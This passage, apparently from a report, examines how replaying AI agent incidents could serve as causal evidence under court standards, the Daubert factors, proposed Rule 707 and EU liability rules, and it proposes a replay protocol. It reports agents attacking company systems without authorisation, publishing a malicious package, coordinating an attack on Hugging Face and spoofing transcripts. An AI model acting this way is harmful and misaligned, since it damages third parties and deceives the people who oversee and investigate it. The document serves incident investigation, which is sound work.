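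Replay evidence bears mostly on the causal connection, but it may also help show awareness of the risk. When Anthropic asked copies of Opus 4.7 about the company's system, on average they gave a 25% probability that it belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. A human tester who attacked despite believing this would look reckless. If a model did so, a jury would have to ask whether the developer or the operator knew that it took such risks.

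*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a jury's percentages of fault can be far from a causal calculation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers of its limits.

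Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67% responsible. If McGee had been watching the road, he would very probably have stopped in time, so his inattention has a probability of necessity close to 1. The jury also found that Tesla's conduct was a cause of the crash. If his inattention and Tesla's conduct were each necessary, Shapley's method would divide the fault equally. The jury did not explain its percentages, but it evidently thought McGee had behaved worse.

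The percentages determined each side's share of the compensation. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33% came to $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. Most of what Tesla owes therefore does not depend directly on its share of the fault.

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

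Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, so Tesla's 33% share of the fault would also affect the punitive damages.

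The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, Tesla's share of the fault could fall from 33% to zero without any new evidence about what caused the crash.

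## What courts and regulators would ask of a replay

A jury can use replay evidence only if a judge admits it, and the evidence then has to meet the standard of proof for that kind of case. Regulators have looser standards but shorter deadlines. Investigators need to know these requirements before they start so they can choose their method in advance and save the right records, which may not be possible later.

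### Standards of proof and the doubled-risk rule

In an American or English civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so a probability over 50% is enough. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on that standard, but 95% is a useful stand-in.

Regulators can often act on less proof of causation than courts need. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A regulator deciding whether to order a fix also cares mostly about preventing the next incident. If 75% of unchanged reruns repeat a dangerous act, the regulator has good reason to intervene even if nobody knows what caused the original act.

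The table gives replay results that would roughly reach each standard.

| Standard | Copies doing harm with the factor | Copies doing harm without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable likelihood | 60% | 40% | 0.33 to 1 |
| More likely than not | 69% | 23% | At least 0.67 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (taken as 95%) | 100% | 4% | 0.96 |

The middle row is the real result for Opus 4.7 and the missing no-access banner. The other two are invented.

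The criminal standard requires more copies as well as a bigger effect. The operator's note stopped every copy of Opus 4.7, which suggests that the note's absence had a probability of necessity of 1. But with only about 48 copies, the true attack rate with the note could still be 6%, and that probability could be as low as 0.91. If about 90 copies had been run with the note and all had stopped, the lower bound would have been 0.95.

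A criminal prosecutor usually also has to prove what a person knew or intended, and reruns made after an incident do not show what the operator's staff knew before it. The defence may find them more useful. Suppose a prosecutor argues that an agent would never have broken into a company unless its user wanted it to. If copies given the same harmless instructions break in during 20% of reruns, the jury has reason to doubt that argument.

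When the main evidence of causation is a difference in rates, some courts have required the alleged cause to more than double the risk. If 10 in 1,000 people fall ill without a drug and 21 in 1,000 with it, the drug seems to account for 11 of the 21 cases, which is just over half. A US appeals court applied this rule in 1995 to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to require a doubling in a case of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The defendant had increased the victim's risk by only 18%, and several judges were wary of deciding causation by statistics alone.

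For edited reruns, the bounds on the probability of necessity mean that the rule can soundly prove a factor was probably necessary, but is poorly suited to proving that it wasn't.

Chance complicates the rule. The missing banner tripled Opus 4.7's rate of acting on the company's site, but with 48 copies in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 5.2. With 100 copies in each group and the same percentages, the whole interval would have been above 2. A civil court does not have to require an interval entirely above 2, since 95% confidence is a convention for guarding against chance findings, and the court only has to decide which explanation is more likely.

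The ratio also depends on how long the copies run. Suppose an instruction leads copies to attack within 5 turns, when they would otherwise have attacked within 50. The instruction would appear to have a very large effect if the reruns stopped after 5 turns, but none if they continued for 50. The difference in speed could still matter to a court, because an operator with good monitoring might have stopped the slower attack.

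### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added to the rule's text that the party must show each of these is more likely than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury as matters of weight.

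This threshold applies to the method and is separate from the standard of proof for the whole case. A judge might find that reruns are probably reliable and admit them, even if they show only a 30% chance that the prompt was to blame.

Judges often assess reliability using five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The factors are a guide, and an expert need not satisfy all of them.

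Reruns do well on testability because anyone with the weights and the transcript can check whether deleting a sentence lowers the attack rate. But even unlimited reruns may not settle whether that sentence caused the original attack.

The known error rate is a replay's weakest point. Investigators can calculate the error due to chance and measure how often their graders misclassify a run. But a judge would also want to know how often the whole method blames the wrong thing, and neither Anthropic nor AISI has published that figure. Measuring it would require staging incidents with a known cause and withholding that cause from the investigators.

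On peer review, Anthropic and AISI both published their investigations themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues say the two also shared and discussed their findings, so an opponent could argue that neither is a fully independent check on the other. But the Supreme Court did not require publication. It valued peer review because it helps expose errors, and Anthropic's release of the Mythos 5 transcript gives outsiders some chance to find them.

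The fourth factor is whether standards control how experts use the method. There is no accepted rule for where to cut a transcript, how many copies to run or who should grade them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often. That was sensible, but in a lawsuit the other side would ask what rate the researchers had counted as too often, and whether they had chosen that limit before seeing the results.

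General acceptance is hard to judge in such a new field. Anthropic and AISI rely on reruns, and academic researchers use similar methods to study reasoning, but an opposing lawyer would quote Anthropic's own warning that behaviour in its reruns may be unrepresentative. Acceptance matters more in states such as New York and Illinois, where it is the main test for new scientific methods.

A judge applying these factors would have good reason to admit a narrow statement, for example that a banner lowered the rate from 69% to 23% under stated conditions. The judge would have less reason to admit an expert's further claim that the missing banner caused the attack. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great.

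### Proposed Rule 707 and the model as a witness

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover someone without expertise who reports what an AI system produced. For example, an operator's employee could ask a copy of the model why it attacked and read the answer to the jury. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence.

The proposal has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, believed criminal courts were already hearing AI evidence without experts.

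In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to have an expert explain how the AI system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to a letter from the advocacy group LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

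Most replay evidence would come with expert testimony, so Rule 702 would apply whether or not Rule 707 is adopted. The commands that the copies issue are closer to measurements than to opinions. But a grader's statement that a run was an attack is an opinion, and so, in effect, is a simulator's guess about how a software maintainer would reply. When the grader and simulator are also language models, the expert has to show that each one is reliable. National Law Review expects disputes over validation methods and error rates to become routine if Rule 707 is adopted, but they could already arise under Rule 702.

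The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating AI statements as hearsay instead, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts generally exclude hearsay, such as a witness repeating what another person said, but admit it under many exceptions. The advisory committee thought the present hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI statements, because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

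Copies of a language model make that objection less clear, since a lawyer could put the same question to a thousand of them, in any wording. When Anthropic pressed copies of Opus 4.7 about who had authorised them, all conceded that no one had. But models often agree with the questioner, so before treating this as a successful cross-examination, a jury would also need to hear how copies respond to questions that lead in the opposite direction.

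### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From 1984, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, which left the courts with the presumption.

The Post Office used records from Horizon, its accounting system, to prosecute people who ran local branches. More than 900 were convicted in cases based on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office. The records showed money missing, and because courts presumed that computers worked properly, the defendants had to raise evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had the information about its bugs.

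In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, criticising the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025.

An AI incident could raise the same problem if a developer's log shows that an operator switched off a safeguard and the operator denies it. The court may presume that the log is right, although the developer runs the logging system and may be the only party able to find a fault in it. The three bugs in Anthropic's service in 2025 show that a provider can take weeks to recognise a fault that affects only some requests.

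The presumption is even less suitable for the reruns, because one rerun is not a reliable guide to the incident even when the language model is working correctly. The party relying on the reruns should have to show how many copies it ran and how much they varied.

### EU rules on disclosure and incidents

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, although one that is substantially modified later may count as a new product.

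A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The duty covers evidence already at the defendant's disposal, which would probably include transcripts and any completed reruns. A court probably could not use it to make a developer perform new ones.

The directive also helps claimants through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume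 it.

These presumptions can change which party an unclear replay disadvantages. Suppose reruns put the probability that a defect was necessary for the harm between 0.33 and 1. This range may not be enough for a claimant who has to prove causation, but if the court has already presumed causation, it does not help the developer disprove it.

American courts are more lenient about lost electronic evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost material was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep it from its opponent. A developer that carelessly deletes old weights may escape that penalty, though the judge can order milder measures.

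The directive would not have helped the companies that the Claude models attacked, because only natural persons can claim under it. It also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof for companies too, but announced its withdrawal in 2025.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died, or 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

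Reruns should not breach that rule because they leave the weights unchanged, but retraining the only saved version would be a problem. The deadlines come too soon for a thorough replay. Anthropic took about six weeks after its first public account to complete its full assessment, and by then it had changed its explanation. The AI Act allows a provider to file an incomplete first report and complete it later, and authorities should treat early causal explanations as provisional.

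Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and an agent in a hacking exercise would not normally be one. The obligations for these systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to new start dates of December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

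Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these models called for a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not described how to do one or what information to use.

### Re-prompted models and sampled logs in copyright cases

Courts have already seen simple versions of this evidence in copyright cases. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it submitted 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such results.

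The two sides were arguing about a recurrence rate. If 200 ordinary prompts reproduced the behavior 100 times, that would be strong evidence of what users receive. Getting 100 reproductions from 50,000 specially designed prompts would mainly show that the model is capable of the behavior.

The newspaper also sought ChatGPT's logs to see what real users had received. In January 2026, the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The logs could also help answer OpenAI's accusation, because they show whether the model reproduced articles for people who were not preparing a lawsuit. Fleet records can provide the same check on reruns after an incident.

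In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing the copyright in their song lyrics. The parties disagreed about how many records they needed to measure rare events such as requests for lyrics, and in May 2025 the court ordered a sample of five million prompts and answers. Anthropic's expert had submitted a statement on the statistics in which one citation had the wrong title and authors, because the company's lawyers had used Claude to format it. The judge struck the paragraph containing that citation.

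*Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by book authors, illustrates the problem of reporting tests selectively. Before suing, the authors' lawyers prompted ChatGPT and put some of the results in their complaint. A magistrate judge ordered them to disclose their other tests, including unsuccessful ones. In August 2024, the district judge overturned that part of the order, holding that the unused prompts were protected because they revealed the lawyers' thinking.

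Under the same protection, a party to an AI incident could have its lawyers try 20 edits, disclose the one that helped, and keep the other 19 secret. None of these copyright cases depended on a replay of an agent's run, but they suggest that ordinary disclosure rules will not always reveal how many attempts a party made to get its result.

### Who controls the evidence

The developer usually has the weights and the most complete logs, while the victims may have almost nothing. When Anthropic tried to notify the companies affected by its incidents, it managed to reach two, and it says neither had detected the activity. They could not have challenged its account from their own investigations. Even AISI, which ran its own tests, had to agree with Anthropic that only a small number of researchers at each organisation could see the unredacted transcripts.

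An outside investigator can reduce this imbalance. The evaluator METR has an agreement to review the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Its initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR in October.

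METR's other work in 2026 shows how much a review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

METR's evaluators had much greater access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. That may be enough for a public report, but an opposing party in court would expect to examine the facts behind an expert's opinion. When those facts include trade secrets, judges normally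 let the other side's experts see them under a confidentiality order.

METR has also investigated another company's incident, the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents coordinated. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the three worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

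They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A replay that starts from a spoofed transcript would reconstruct a run that never happened, even if the investigator performed it carefully. Investigators therefore need to check transcripts against records the agent could not change, such as network logs kept on a separate machine.

In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the findings. That possibility puts pressure even on unpaid investigators. Courts routinely accept experts paid by one of the parties, which is a much closer tie, but they let the other side cross-examine those experts and call its own. That check is missing when the developer chooses a single investigator to admit.

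In July 2026, METR proposed questions that outside investigations should answer and the access they might need. It wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In an earlier, more detailed proposal about records, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep three kinds of information and give it to investigators on request: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Each can help test a different explanation. For example, a customer service agent may give poor advice because a limit on requests stopped it from looking up an order. The tool's error records would show this, although the agent's answer might not.

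They also point out that public incident databases rely on volunteers and usually lack sensitive material such as the model's reasoning. A replay is impossible without that material.

### A protocol for both sides

The developer should copy the exact weights, the serving software and all the logs before anyone fixes anything. It should publish a hash of each file or give the hashes to a court, so that anyone can later detect a change. A neutral party should hold a second copy of the logs. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased search results that the newspaper's experts had stored on machines OpenAI provided. They recovered much of the data, but without its original file names and folder structure.

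The parties should then agree in writing on what they will test. The following plan would suit a dispute over whether Anthropic's failure to list the permitted systems caused Mythos 5 to publish its malicious package.

| Item | What the parties agree beforehand |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The original; the original with a list of permitted systems; the original with a neutral sentence |
| Models | Mythos 5 and one named comparator |
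| Starting point | The beginning of the task, in a sealed simulator that both sides have checked against real runs |
| Harmful act | Any attempt to prepare or publish malicious code for a public registry |
| Length | Until the first such attempt, or 200 actions |
| Copies | 100 for each combination of prompt and model, 600 in total |
| Exclusions | Runs in which the simulator crashes, and no others |

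The prompt with a list should be one that a careful operator could have written before the incident. The parties can run preliminary trials to check that everything works, but should disclose all of them. English patent courts already have a suitable procedure. A party that wants to rely on an experiment performed for the case must give notice of the facts it hopes to prove and full details of the experiment, and the other side can ask to inspect it.

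People who do not know which prompt or model a run used should grade the results. They should see the commands and tool results but not the opening prompt or the model's reasoning, since reasoning has misled an automated monitor before. Two people should grade each run separately, and a third should settle disagreements. If there are too many runs for people to grade, a language model can do most of the grading, and people can check a random sample from every combination of prompt and model.

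The graders should also receive some runs with known answers, mixed in with the rest. If they detect a share s of true attacks and wrongly flag a share f of harmless runs, and they report a rate m, the true rate is about

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a reported rate of 58% means a true rate of 60%. The investigators should check s and f separately for each prompt.

A neutral laboratory could estimate how often the whole method blames the wrong factor by staging perhaps 40 harmless incidents. It would plant a known cause in some and ensure that the suspected factor had no effect in the others. If the investigators got two of the 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 17%. The laboratory would need to do this only once for each version of the method, and the result would fill the largest gap under *Daubert*.

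The final report should give every result, including those that favour the other side, with both a best estimate and a range. Suppose 60 of 100 copies of Mythos 5 make an attempt with the original prompt, and 15 of 100 do so when the prompt includes the list. The list's absence then multiplies the rate by four, with a confidence interval of about 2.4 to 6.6. The probability that its absence was necessary for the attempt is at least 0.75 on the best estimate, and at least 0.59 at the bottom of the interval. Either figure would meet the civil standard if the court accepts that the simulator is realistic enough.

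The other side should then repeat the experiment with its own staff, graders and random draws. Its expert can do this without taking a copy of the weights, by submitting the agreed prompts to a sealed server and receiving the full outputs. The other side should also be able to use a different simulator, to check whether the result depends on assumptions built into the first.

If two laboratories each run 100 copies and the true rate is 15%, their results will usually be within 10 percentage points of each other. If the gap is larger, they should compare hashes, settings and a sample of graded runs to find out what differed. If they still disagree, the judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 to rerun the disputed condition.
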